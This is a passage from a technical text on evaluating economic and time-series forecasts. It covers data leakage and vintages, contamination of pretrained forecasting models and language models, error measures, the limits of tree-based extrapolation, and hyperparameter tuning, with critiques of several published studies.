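Another leak occurs when a researcher trains one model on many series that end on different dates. If one series stops in 2019 and another runs through 2020, training on the second can give the model information about the pandemic that it then uses to forecast the first. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this can easily happen with data from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, whose series do not line up by date. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz that shows how large the effect can be. A model trained on bus,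 road and train traffic, but never on the metro itself, forecast metro ridership in Madrid. When the training series stopped before the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When they continued through it, the error was 248, which is 43% lower. Ending every series on the same calendar date prevents this leak.

### Revisions and data vintages

Even a correctly dated dataset may contain revised figures that nobody had at the time. US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2022 was first estimated at −1.4% at an annual rate, then revised to −1.5% a month later and −1.6% a month after that. A *data vintage* is a series as published on a given date, before later revisions. To reconstruct what a forecaster knew at a forecast origin τ, the researcher applies an *as-of* rule, which takes the latest figure published on or before τ for each earlier period. For a forecast made on 10 June 2022, the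 rule gives −1.5% for the first quarter. ALFRED, an archive kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, records when each vintage of many US series was published.

The researcher can legitimately fill every training row from the latest vintage available at the forecast origin, or fill each row with the figures known at that row's own date. The latest vintage has better estimates of the past, but its older rows have been revised many times and its newest row not at all. The researcher therefore fits the model to revised figures and then applies it to a first estimate. Using the figures known at each row's date makes the training rows resemble the forecast row, but it leaves out later corrections that were available at the origin.

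Economists have worried about data revisions since at least the 1950s, but for a long time each had to collect old figures by hand. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a public collection of quarterly US data vintages starting in November 1965, which took eight years to assemble. Some revisions are large. Business investment growth in the first half of the 1990s was 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage but only 2.7% in the 1999 vintage.

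Data revisions affect some forecasts more than others. Croushore and Stark cite Diebold and Rudebusch's 1991 finding that the US index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much less accurately with real-time data than with revised data. They also cite studies that disagree about whether preliminary data cause large or modest forecast errors. In their 2002 follow-up, *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Stark and Croushore warned that the RMSE can be deceptively low on the latest data. In *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability With Real-Time Data* (2009), Clark and McCracken worked out how revisions affect tests that compare two models' accuracy.

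The researcher also has to decide which version of the outcome to score against. The latest figure is usually the best estimate of what happened, but it may measure something different from what the forecaster was trying to predict. In Croushore and Stark's data, the headline measure of US output changes from GNP to GDP in 1992, and the method for calculating real growth changes in 1996. A forecaster in 1985 could not be expected to anticipate either change. An early release avoids most of these changes but is based on less complete information. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* includes separate files of first, second and third releases for this kind of use. The researcher should choose a release in advance and score every model against it. This choice applies only to scoring, and the outcomes in the training rows still have to be the versions available at the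 origin.

### Does real-time data change the ranking?

Agyekum and Obese ran the same evaluation on real-time and revised US data. They forecast annual consumer price (CPI) inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead with eight models, using an expanding window and re-estimating every month. They gave the models up to nine predictors: current inflation and two lags, unemployment and its gap from a five-year average, payroll growth, GDP growth, the gap between long and short interest rates, and inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The table gives the RMSE of six models in percentage points, first on real-time data and then on revised data.

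| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| Phillips curve (inflation and unemployment gap) | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| Least squares, all nine predictors | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 0.91 / 0.85 | 1.49 / 1.39 | 2.00 / 1.77 |
| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
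| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |

Agyekum and Obese found no statistically significant differences between real-time and revised data after setting aside one numerical error. Most of the differences are also small. The main exception is least squares with all nine predictors, whose RMSE at 12 months is 0.39 higher on real-time data. That is enough to reverse its ranking against the random forest, which it narrowly beats on revised data but clearly loses to on real-time data.

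Agyekum and Obese report 208, 206 and 204 forecasts at the three horizons, but these may be counts of rows in the dataset, because they required 60 months of training data before the first forecast and elsewhere mention roughly 150 recursive steps. They also used final, revised CPI inflation as the outcome in both versions, so the "real-time" models were trained on slightly revised outcomes. This probably matters little, since CPI revisions are tiny. More seriously, their description of the loop doesn't mention leaving out the latest training rows, whose outcomes were still unknown at the forecast origin. If those rows stayed in, flexible models would gain most at long horizons, where boosting does so well.

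Agyekum and Obese measured which predictors the forest used with SHAP values, which divide the difference between a forecast and the model's average forecast among the predictors. The method starts from the average forecast and reveals the predictors' values one at a time. A predictor's SHAP value is the change in the forecast when its value is revealed, averaged over every possible order. Suppose the average forecast is 2.5%, and it becomes 3.3% with CPI inflation alone, 3.1% with PCE inflation alone and 3.5% with both. CPI inflation adds 0.8 percentage points if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.6. PCE inflation adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. The two values sum to 1.0, the difference between 2.5% and 3.5%.

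Agyekum and Obese calculated SHAP values for each of the forest's three-month forecasts, using the forest fitted at that origin, and averaged their absolute values. With revised data, PCE inflation was the most important predictor, averaging 0.778, compared with 0.223 for current CPI inflation. With real-time data, PCE inflation fell to 0.039 and CPI inflation rose to 0.834. The forest's RMSE was nearly the same in both cases. The two inflation measures move closely together, so a forest can swap one for the other with little effect on its forecasts. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the reliance on PCE inflation comes largely from hindsight. In their view, the first PCE figures are so unreliable that a forest trained on real-time data learns not to use them.

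However, the revision figures behind this explanation look wrong. Agyekum and Obese report that annual GDP growth changed by as much as 15.1 percentage points between the first release and the latest one, which they attribute to a 2023 update of the national accounts. The largest change for PCE inflation was 11.1 points, compared with 1.0 for payroll growth and 0.4 for CPI inflation. The likely cause is a mixture of base years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis occasionally changes the base year of real GDP and the PCE index, which shifts the level of the whole series. As Croushore and Stark explain, a new base year does not affect real growth rates under the method in use since 1996. But it creates false growth if someone divides a level on the new base by the previous year's level on the old one. If the change raises all levels by 10%, an economy that has not grown appears to have grown by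 10%.

The pattern of revisions fits this error. Neither payrolls, which are a count of jobs, nor the CPI, which has kept the same base period throughout, shows huge revisions. The signs of the average revisions also fit. A later base year values the same output at higher prices, which raises real GDP, so the first-release growth rates would be too high and the average revision would be negative, as it is, at −1.8 points. A price index set to 100 in a later year has lower levels, so its average revision should be positive, and it is +1.4 points. The 15-point revision therefore almost certainly comes from mixed base years, although proving it would require checking the original levels.

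If the same growth rates went into the real-time dataset, the forest may have ignored PCE inflation because of a data error rather than genuine revisions. The nine-predictor regression's poor real-time results would also be doubtful, since false jumps of ten points can badly distort a linear fit. Agyekum and Obese's formula for the real-time data takes every figure as of a single date, which would avoid the error if they followed it for both levels in each growth rate. Researchers should always calculate a growth rate from two levels in the same vintage.

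### Pretrained time-series models

All the models so far are fitted from scratch at each origin. Developers train a *time-series foundation model*, such as Amazon's Chronos or Google's TimesFM, only once, on a huge collection of series, and users then apply it to new series without refitting it. Retraining it at every origin would take far too much computation. A model from 2024 used to forecast 2008 may therefore have learned from the 2008 data, or from other series that reflect the same crisis.

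Meyer and colleagues traced the training and test data of 22 such models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been in any model's training data. One Australian electricity dataset was used to train some models and to test others, including Chronos and TimesFM, on supposedly unseen data.

They also tested whether a model can learn about a series from others that cover the same period. They trained a small neural network from scratch on 484 series, including seven stock indexes but not the S&P 500. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, and in the other it ran through 2020. Less than 1% of the second version's training observations had leaked, but its average error in forecasting the S&P 500 during the crash, up to 1 May 2020, was about 190 points, 12% lower than the first version's 217. After that the two were equally accurate.

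In a large commercial model the effect may be smaller. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared US rain gauges whose records were in Chronos's training data with nearby gauges whose records were not. They estimated that training on a gauge's own record improved the model's score by at most 5 to 6%. The gauges in the training data were slightly harder to forecast, including for five models that had apparently not been trained on them. The researchers then trained several models further on data containing planted copies of particular series. Most needed between 8 and 80 exposures to an exact copy before their forecasts of it noticeably improved, and one, Moirai, showed no effect after 320. The researchers estimated that Chronos was trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once.

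These results are reassuring, but they cover only one model and one variable. Daily rainfall is mostly noise, and smoother series may be easier to memorise. The study could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5% or more, and it did not measure what Chronos gained from other records of the same storms. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Moirai generally did worse on a benchmark after it was retrained without that benchmark's training data.

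Benchmark designers have responded mainly with disclosure rules. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 forecasting tasks and requires anyone who submits a pretrained model to report which of the datasets it trained on. If a model trained on a task's dataset, the benchmark replaces its score on that task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. Dropping the task for that model alone would leave models tested on different tasks, and dropping it for everyone would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. The reported overlap ranges from none for Chronos-2 to 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, with TimesFM-2.5 at 10%. The ranking of the other models did not change when Moirai-2.0 and every task that any of them had trained on were left out.

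The rule relies on honesty, and several of the benchmark's authors also developed Chronos. Disclosure also puts most newer models at a disadvantage, since they score better than Chronos-Bolt. Shchur and colleagues see no practical alternative for a public benchmark, because nobody can yet detect training overlap reliably. One reason, according to Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, is that an unusually low error may mean either that the model memorised a series or that the series is smooth and easy to forecast. The disclosure rule also ignores training on related series from the same period, or on the same data at a different frequency. Meyer and colleagues argue that training on a different frequency should count, because hourly and daily versions of a series contain much of the same information.

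Meyer and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Developers may train on anything, but all the test data must come from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This closes both routes but leaves little test data. For a model released at the start of 2026, only three new quarters of US GDP figures were available by December. Newer data may also be easier or harder to forecast than older data. In the rainfall study, records from after the models' release were easier to forecast, and the difference was about twice the size of the effect that Yang and colleagues were trying to measure. Models can still be ranked fairly on new data because they are all tested on the same outcomes, but a drop in accuracy after the training date does not prove that the earlier results were contaminated.

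### Language models as forecasters

The same problem is worse with large language models, because their training text includes news reports of the outcomes. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past US statistics without giving it internet access. Its answers were fairly accurate for quarterly unemployment and consumer prices back to the Second World War. They were much worse for GDP growth, where they blended first estimates with later revisions even when the researchers asked for only one of them. For a typical past date, there was also a good chance that the model treated some major figures as published when they were not. Such a model can't reliably reproduce a data vintage, and it is even less able to exclude later events from its forecasts.

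*The Memorization Problem* (2025) reports that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not stop it from recalling exact values. Hiding names and dates also fails, because the model can work them out from context. The recall stops at the end of the training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Llama 3.3, whose training data end in December 2023. A measure of memorisation was clearly positive for earlier years and almost zero for 2024.

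In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared simulated forecasts with forecasts made in real time. When researchers prompt a language model to forecast inflation as if from a past date, it is about as accurate as standard benchmarks. But the US inflation forecasts that the team collected from ChatGPT in real time were largely inaccurate and out of date.

One remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces a family of language models trained from scratch with annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A researcher can use the 2015 model for origins in 2016, the 2016 model for origins in 2017, and so on, which is the closest equivalent to re-estimation. But the models have only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones, so their results are weak evidence of what a larger model could have done. Their knowledge is also up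 to a year old by the end of each year. Testing a commercial model only on outcomes after its training cutoff avoids the size problem but gives a short test period. The release date is a safer boundary than the stated cutoff, since developers may add later material in the final stages of training.

A model that can search the web can find the outcome even if its training data ends before the forecast origin. Some benchmarks therefore replay the past with a frozen collection of documents from before the origin. This keeps the outcome out of the search results, but it doesn't remove what the model has already memorised. Xu and colleagues also note that nobody knows how well replayed results match live ones.

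The most secure method is to file forecasts before the outcome exists. The exact time of filing matters. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes a model that searches for current information. Before the official release, its estimates of annual US consumer price inflation in March clustered around 2.6%. The published figure was 3.3%, and within hours the model's estimates had moved to match it. A forecast marked only with the release date could have been made before or after the release. Shchur and colleagues consider filing in advance poorly suited to developing models because it is slow.

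## Putting linear and tree-based models on one error metric

A researcher who is only comparing regressions can often avoid replaying history. She fits each one to the full sample and calculates an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Akaike's criterion (AIC) is

AIC = −2 log L + 2k,

where k is the number of estimated parameters and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k log n, where n is the number of observations. The model with the lowest value wins. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a result that, for time-series models in large samples, choosing by AIC amounts to choosing the lowest mean squared error one step ahead. Where AIC applies, it is a cheap substitute for an out-of-sample evaluation.

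An information criterion that combines −2 log L with a parameter count k can't be applied directly to a random forest, which averages past outcomes without assuming a probability distribution for them and so has no likelihood. The researcher could assume normal errors, which turns −2 log L into n times the log of the average squared residual, plus a constant, but she would still need a value for k. The number of group averages is a poor choice. A forest of 500 trees with 40 groups each contains 20,000 of them, all calculated from perhaps 200 observations, and adding another 500 trees doubles that number even though it makes the forecasts more stable.

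Statisticians have therefore tried to replace k with a measure of flexibility. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) gives versions of both criteria that use a model's degrees of freedom. In an ordinary regression, these equal the number of coefficients. For other models, one definition takes ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ, the rate at which a fitted value changes with its own outcome, and sums it over all observations. If a tree puts every observation in its own group, each fitted value moves one for one with its outcome, and the sum is n.

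Hauenstein, Dormann and Wood (2016), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom*, estimated this sum for a random forest and got values around zero, as if the fitted values did not depend on the outcomes. They suggest that the forest's randomness masked the effect of the small changes they made to the outcomes. The R package they used may also be a cause. By default, it predicts each training observation from the trees grown without it, so the observation's outcome can't affect its own fitted value. They found repeated cross-validation more robust and faster. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) also estimates forests' degrees of freedom, but *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) reports that such estimates do not always track how well a forest predicts.

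In-sample R², the share of variance that a model explains in its own training data, can be computed for any model but favors flexible ones. According to *To Bag is to Prune* (2020), forests typically have an exceptionally high R² in sample and a much lower, though still competitive, R² out of sample. Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, gives an extreme case from Canadian inflation. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, had an in-sample R² of 0.999, which implies a typical error of about 0.05 percentage points. Its one-month forecasts had an RMSE of 0.920, compared with 0.486 for an ARIMA model, which forecasts a series or its changes from past values and past errors.

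Computing a loss on unseen outcomes does not require a likelihood or a parameter count, and a model that fits noise has a higher loss because its forecast errors are larger.

### Four error measures and their denominators

For P forecasts with errors e = y − ŷ, these are the usual measures:

| Measure | Formula | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE | √(Σe²/P) | In the units of the series; large errors count heavily |
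| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Σ\|e\|/P | In the units of the series; errors count in proportion to their size |
| Relative RMSE | RMSE of model / RMSE of benchmark | Below 1 beats the benchmark |
| Out-of-sample R² | 1 − MSE of model / MSE of benchmark | Above 0 beats the benchmark |

MSE is the mean squared error. The last two rows contain the same information because out-of-sample R² is 1 minus the square of the relative RMSE. For example, a relative RMSE of 0.95 corresponds to an R² of about 0.10. In the earlier example with eight observations, the R² against the historical mean is 0.83 for the line and 0.56 for the tree. All the squared-error measures rank models identically on the same forecasts, but the MAE may rank them differently.

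Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) emphasise in *The out-of-sample R²* that out-of-sample R² compares two forecasts. It can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. Negative values are common in finance, where the benchmark is usually the historical mean. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), only the dividend-price ratio, out of a standard list of predictors, had robust predictive power out of sample. The other predictors had negative out-of-sample R² values.

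The mean in the denominator, like the model in the numerator, should use only data known at the forecast origin. If that mean comes from n independent observations, its expected squared error as a forecast is (n + 1)/n times the variance of the series, because the mean itself is an estimate. Some researchers instead use the mean of the test outcomes, which nobody knew in advance. In a test window of four independent outcomes, squared deviations from the window's own mean average only three quarters of the variance. A forecaster who predicted the true mean would then score about 1 − 1/0.75, or −0.33.

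Averaging R² across years can also change the result. Suppose the benchmark's MSE is 4 in a turbulent year and 0.1 in a calm one, while the model's is 1 and 0.2. The yearly R² values are 0.75 and −1, which average −0.125, so the model appears worse than the benchmark. Adding up the squared errors before computing R² gives 1 − 1.2/4.1, or 0.71. Hawinkel and colleagues call these the averaging and pooling approaches. Pooling is usually safer for short test windows because a small denominator can't dominate the result.

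*Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (Roshka, 2026) shows how much R² can depend on the mean used in its denominator. Roshka forecasts 93 quarterly series, mostly US companies' percentile ranks on investment measures, with and without separate models for some groups of series. The separate models reduced the RMSE from 0.176 to 0.164. For the same forecasts, R² rose from 0.630 to 0.677 (a gain of 0.047) when the denominator used what Roshka describes as each series' test-window mean, and from 0.461 to 0.528 (a gain of 0.067) when it used the training mean.

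However, the first denominator can't be the one described. Squared deviations are smallest around a sample's own mean, so switching to the training mean could only enlarge the denominator. That would raise R² and shrink the gain, the opposite of what Roshka reports. Dividing each MSE by 1 − R² gives denominators of about 0.083 and 0.057. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, so the first figures probably use a single mean for the whole panel. If so, forecasting every series with its own training mean would have an R² of about 0.31, and much of the 0.630 reflects lasting differences between companies.

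The second method clearly improves on the first. Its MSE is about 87% of the first's under either denominator, because the denominator cancels in the ratio of the two MSEs. Reporting that ratio, or the RMSEs themselves, avoids the problem.

### What has to match besides the formula

Two models can be scored with the same error measure on different forecasting tasks. Agyekum's study compares six models of monthly Canadian inflation over January 2012 to April 2026, using an expanding window that first ends in August 2020. The models are ARIMA, a random forest, XGBoost, two neural networks and a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that forecasts inflation and unemployment together from the past values of both. The table lists what a researcher should hold constant and what Agyekum did.

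| Condition | Agyekum's comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Target and transformation | ARIMA models monthly changes in inflation; the trees apparently forecast its level |
| Origins and scored dates | The same for all models: 57 forecasts at one, three and six months, 45 at twelve |
| Information set | ARIMA uses only past inflation; the others also use unemployment, and the trees the calendar month |
| Benchmark | The better of ARIMA and the VAR; no no-change forecast |
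| Refitting | Trees every month, neural networks every three months |
| Tuning | AIC chooses the ARIMA and VAR lags; the trees have fixed settings |

Scoring the models only on dates that all six have in common is good practice, though many studies don't do it. The refitting schedules differ because neural networks are slow to train. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a similar custom, in which forecasters usually refit ARIMA at every origin but often refit machine-learning models only occasionally and just give them new inputs in between. If refitting the slow model every month isn't feasible, the researcher can also refit the fast ones on the slower schedule and see how much of the gap in error remains.

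Agyekum tuned the models unequally, searching 50 ARIMA specifications but giving each tree method a single set of hyperparameters. This probably hurt XGBoost more than the forest. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) leaves boosting out of its automatic forecasting tool because boosting needs precise tuning, while forests tend to work well with default settings. The ARIMA search was also flawed because it used AIC to choose between models with and without differencing. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against this because differencing reduces the number of observations, so the likelihoods are no longer computed on the same data.

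The difference in information is easier to fix. The trees had up to 35 predictors, including twelve lags each of inflation and unemployment. A penalised linear regression on the same predictors would show whether any advantage came from the trees or from the extra predictors.

Linear and tree-based models can be given the same information in different columns. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, point out that rearranging the predictors linearly leaves least-squares forecasts unchanged. If a regression contains this month's interest rate and last month's, replacing the second with the change between them only changes the coefficients. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it can separate months when the rate rose from months when it fell with one split on the change, but needs many splits on the two levels to approximate the same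 rule. In their evaluation of 10 monthly indicators over 38 years, specifications with less usual transformations, such as moving averages and levels, had the lowest RMSE for eight indicators one month ahead and nine indicators three months ahead. Across all horizons, the best model was nonlinear in most of the cases where such a specification had the lowest RMSE.

They found a similar asymmetry when forecasting average growth over several months. A researcher can forecast the average directly, or forecast each month separately and average the results. The two methods are equivalent with least squares but differ with penalised or tree-based models, where averaging the monthly forecasts improved accuracy by as much as 30%. A researcher who gives every model data transformed to suit a regression may therefore underrate the trees. A fairer rule is to let each model use any transformation of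 a common information set, and to choose among the transformations using data available at the forecast origin.

### Matching the loss to the forecast

A loss function also determines which number a forecaster should report when she is uncertain. Under squared error, the expected loss of a forecast f is the variance of the outcome plus (mean − f)², so the best forecast is the mean. Under absolute error, raising f slightly increases the loss if the outcome is below f and reduces it if the outcome is above. These effects balance when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of f, so the best forecast is the median.

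The difference appears even within a single group of a regression tree. Suppose the group's five past outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and future outcomes follow the same pattern. A standard tree forecasts their mean, 2, with an average squared error of 4 and an average absolute error of 1.6. If the researcher forecasts the median, 1, instead, the average squared error rises to 5 and the average absolute error falls to 1. Both versions use the same splits, so which one looks better depends only on whether the metric is squared or absolute error.

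*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading a mismatch between the forecast and the error metric can be. It simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset value that is never negative and occasionally very high. One forecaster knows the process that generates the data and reports the mean for each day. Another always forecasts 0.05. The informed forecaster has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But her absolute error is slightly higher, 0.97 against 0.96, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and on any day it is only 0.455 times the mean. If she reports the median instead, her absolute error falls to 0.86.

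Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the loss function in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean. Least squares and standard regression trees both aim at the mean, so RMSE suits a comparison between them. To use MAE, the researcher should fit a median regression and trees that minimise absolute error and predict the median of each leaf. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers in which researchers fit their own new method to absolute errors, fit its rivals to squared errors, and then compare them all on MAE.

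Taking logarithms can cause the same mismatch. If the errors in the logs are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, exponentiating the forecast gives the median of the original series, and the mean is 13% higher. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean is only 0.5% higher.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice to fit and judge a model with the same error measure. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and co-authors in which using different measures made no significant difference to accuracy. That result is compatible with a mismatch mattering elsewhere, since the mean and median coincide when outcomes are symmetric. The mismatch should matter most for strongly skewed series, such as volatility or sales of an item that few people buy.

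### Forecasts outside the training range

A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can't forecast a value outside their range. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives the example of corn yields, where a forest can never forecast a record, even when the trend points to one.

Boosted trees are slightly less restricted because they add contributions together. Suppose the outcome has been 0 when two predictors were both low and 2 when only one was high, and the two have never been high together. Boosting with one-split trees can forecast 4 when both are high, whereas a forest can't go above 2. But a boosted forecast also stops changing once every predictor is past its last split. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) gives the same warning about XGBoost as about forests. The problem extends beyond trees. *From Tables to Time*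 (2025) reports that TabPFN-TS, a pretrained neural model, keeps its forecasts within or close to the range of the outcomes it receives as context.

To forecast changes, the researcher replaces the target yₜ₊ₕ with yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ in every training row, then adds the latest value to the predicted change to get a forecast of the level. If a series has risen by 2 every period and now stands at 20, a forest fitted to levels forecasts at most 20, while one fitted to one-period changes forecasts 22. Because yₜ is known at the origin, the error in the level equals the error in the change, so the researcher can compare the RMSE of a model fitted to changes with that of a model fitted to levels. Out-of-sample R² still depends on whether the benchmark is the historical mean of the level or of the change. For a series with a strong trend, the historical mean of the level is such a poor forecast that almost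 any model beats it.

Martínez and Frías measured the effect by forecasting the 23,000 yearly series of the M4 competition six years ahead. In about 76% of the series, the outcomes went outside their historical range. To compare series in different units, they divided each series' MAE by the average error of a one-year no-change forecast over that series' history. The table shows the mean of this ratio.

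| Method | Scaled error |
| --- | --- |
| Regression tree, no transformation | 7.90 |
| Regression tree, differenced where a test suggested it | 4.02 |
| Regression tree, relative to the recent average | 3.39 |
| Random forest, relative to the recent average | 3.17 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.44 |
| ARIMA | 3.40 |

"Relative to the recent average" means that the mean of the last five values was subtracted from both the predictors and the target, then added back to the forecast. This transformation more than halved the tree's error. The gap between the best forest and ARIMA is far smaller than that reduction, so comparing an untransformed tree with ARIMA, which has differencing built in, would mostly measure the effect of differencing. These results come from a single origin per series, but the effect of the transformation is too large for that to matter much.

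Differencing only partly removes the limit. A forest fitted to changes still can't forecast a bigger change than any it was trained on, and moving a predictor beyond its historical range has no further effect on the forecast.

The same limit affects Agyekum's results. Canadian inflation rose from near zero to 8.1% in June 2022, repeatedly setting new highs for the sample. At the one-month horizon, the forest's RMSE during the surge was 1.483, compared with 0.584 for ARIMA. The gap narrowed in the disinflation that followed, when the forest's RMSE was 0.493 and ARIMA's was 0.360. ARIMA's clear advantage at this horizon may come as much from differencing as from linearity.

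At longer horizons the ranking reverses:

| Horizon | ARIMA | Random forest | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.486 | 1.123 | 0.920 |
| 3 months | 1.089 | 1.300 | 1.156 |
| 6 months | 1.783 | 1.315 | 1.294 |
| 12 months | 3.320 | 1.069 | 0.943 |

Agyekum attributes the reversal to the trees capturing nonlinear interactions, but the forest's reported twelve-month RMSE of 1.069 looks too low to be possible. As of June 2021, the highest inflation rate in the sample was 3.6%, so a forest fitted to levels could not have forecast more than that for June 2022, when inflation was 8.1%. Repeating the calculation for each month of 2022 gives squared errors that add up to at least 115, so the RMSE over 45 forecasts would be at least 1.6 even if every other forecast was perfect.

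The more likely explanation is misaligned training rows, which would give the trees outcomes from up to eleven months after the forecast origin. That would make a twelve-month forecast about as easy as a one-month forecast, which is consistent with the trees' almost identical errors at the two horizons. The same result could occur without this error if the trees were fitted to changes after all, or if the scored dates omit much of 2022.

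### What the ranking applies to

An RMSE measures the accuracy of the whole forecasting procedure, including the predictors, the target transformation, the estimation window, the refitting schedule and the rule for choosing hyperparameters. Giacomini and White (2006) took this view in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, where their test evaluates the estimation procedure along with the model.

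Agyekum's VAR had the worst twelve-month RMSE of the six models, 4.057. AIC chose eleven lags, so each equation has 22 lag coefficients, estimated from at most 172 months of data. BIC and a third criterion chose one lag. The result is evidence against an eleven-lag VAR chosen by AIC on a short sample. Agyekum does not report results for a one-lag VAR, which may have forecast much better.

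## Tuning, re-estimation schedules and computing cost

The number of lags in a vector autoregression, the penalty in a ridge regression and the depth of a tree are all hyperparameters. If a researcher chooses them again at each forecast origin, using only the data available then, a poor choice worsens the forecasts and raises the RMSE, but the evaluation remains valid. If she instead tries twenty settings and reports the one with the lowest RMSE over the P scored forecasts, that RMSE is too low because she used the same outcomes to choose the model and to score it. However, tuning at each origin usually takes far more computing than the rest of the evaluation.

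### Choosing settings at a forecast origin

Tuning by information criterion takes the least computation. The researcher fits each candidate once to all the rows available at the origin and keeps the one with the lowest AIC or BIC. This works for choosing lag lengths but, for the reasons given earlier, not for choosing the depth of a forest.

A forecaster can tune any model by holding back the latest part of the training data. Suppose she has 200 months of data at the forecast origin, a 12-month horizon, and validates on the outcomes of the last 40 months. She fits each setting to the rows with outcomes up to month 149, skips those with outcomes in months 150 to 160, and forecasts months 161 to 200. She needs the gap because anyone forecasting month 161 a year ahead would have had data only up to month 149. She then refits the best setting to all the available rows. The validation months are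 probably the ones most like the near future, but there are only 40 of them, and they may not include a recession. *lassopack* (2019), which presents a Stata package for penalised regressions, describes a more thorough version that refits the model before each validation forecast, with either an expanding or a fixed-length window. Here that would take 40 fits per setting instead of one.

K-fold cross-validation uses every row for validation, so the chosen settings depend less on one stretch of data. Inside the loop, all K groups come from before the origin, so even a random split can't leak later outcomes into the score, but it can still favour the wrong settings. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) is the source of the condition mentioned earlier, that a pure autoregression must have uncorrelated errors.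 According to *lassopack*, this means K-fold works for an autoregression with too many lags, as long as nothing else is badly wrong with the model. An autoregression with too few lags usually fails the condition.

Correlated errors make K-fold cross-validation unreliable because a held-out month's neighbours are still in the training data. Suppose an outcome is a constant plus an error, the errors of neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.8, and the only predictor is the date. A very deep tree forecasts a held-out month with the outcome of the month next to it. Its expected squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times the variance of the errors, compared with about 1 for a tree with no splits, which forecasts the average. K-fold cross-validation therefore favours the deep tree. But in a forecast twelve months ahead, the nearest known outcome is a year old. If the correlation shrinks by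 the same factor each month, it falls to 0.8¹², or about 0.07, and the deep tree's expected squared error rises to 1.86 times the variance, nearly twice that of the tree with no splits.

The researcher can test the errors for correlation with Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar*, an R function that runs K-fold cross-validation on autoregressions. It includes a Ljung–Box test, which checks the residuals for correlation at many lags at once (24 by default). However, direct forecasts more than one period ahead usually fail the condition that errors be uncorrelated, even when the model is right. For example, the errors of two year-ahead forecasts made a month apart are correlated because both contain the same eleven months of unpredicted shocks.

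One remedy is to leave a gap around the held-out data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version that holds out one observation at a time and also drops the l observations on either side of it. With l = 3, each fit loses up to seven rows. Each setting needs about as many fits as there are observations, which is slow for a forest. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) cites a recommendation to use blocked K-fold for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Each group is a run of consecutive months, so only the rows at its edges have neighbours in the training data. Dropping at least h − 1 rows at each edge makes the method more suitable for direct forecasts. If relationships drift, the latest data are still safer for validation, because blocked K-fold weights a setting's accuracy in 1965 as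 heavily as its accuracy last year.

### Tuning once on an earlier period

The researcher can also tune the hyperparameters once and then keep them fixed. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate from 130 predictors, using an expanding window of data that starts in February 1960. They re-estimated the models every month from January 1980 and used the forecasts for 1980–1999 to choose the hyperparameters. They then tested the models on outcomes from 2000 onwards, keeping the hyperparameters fixed but still re-estimating the parameters each month.

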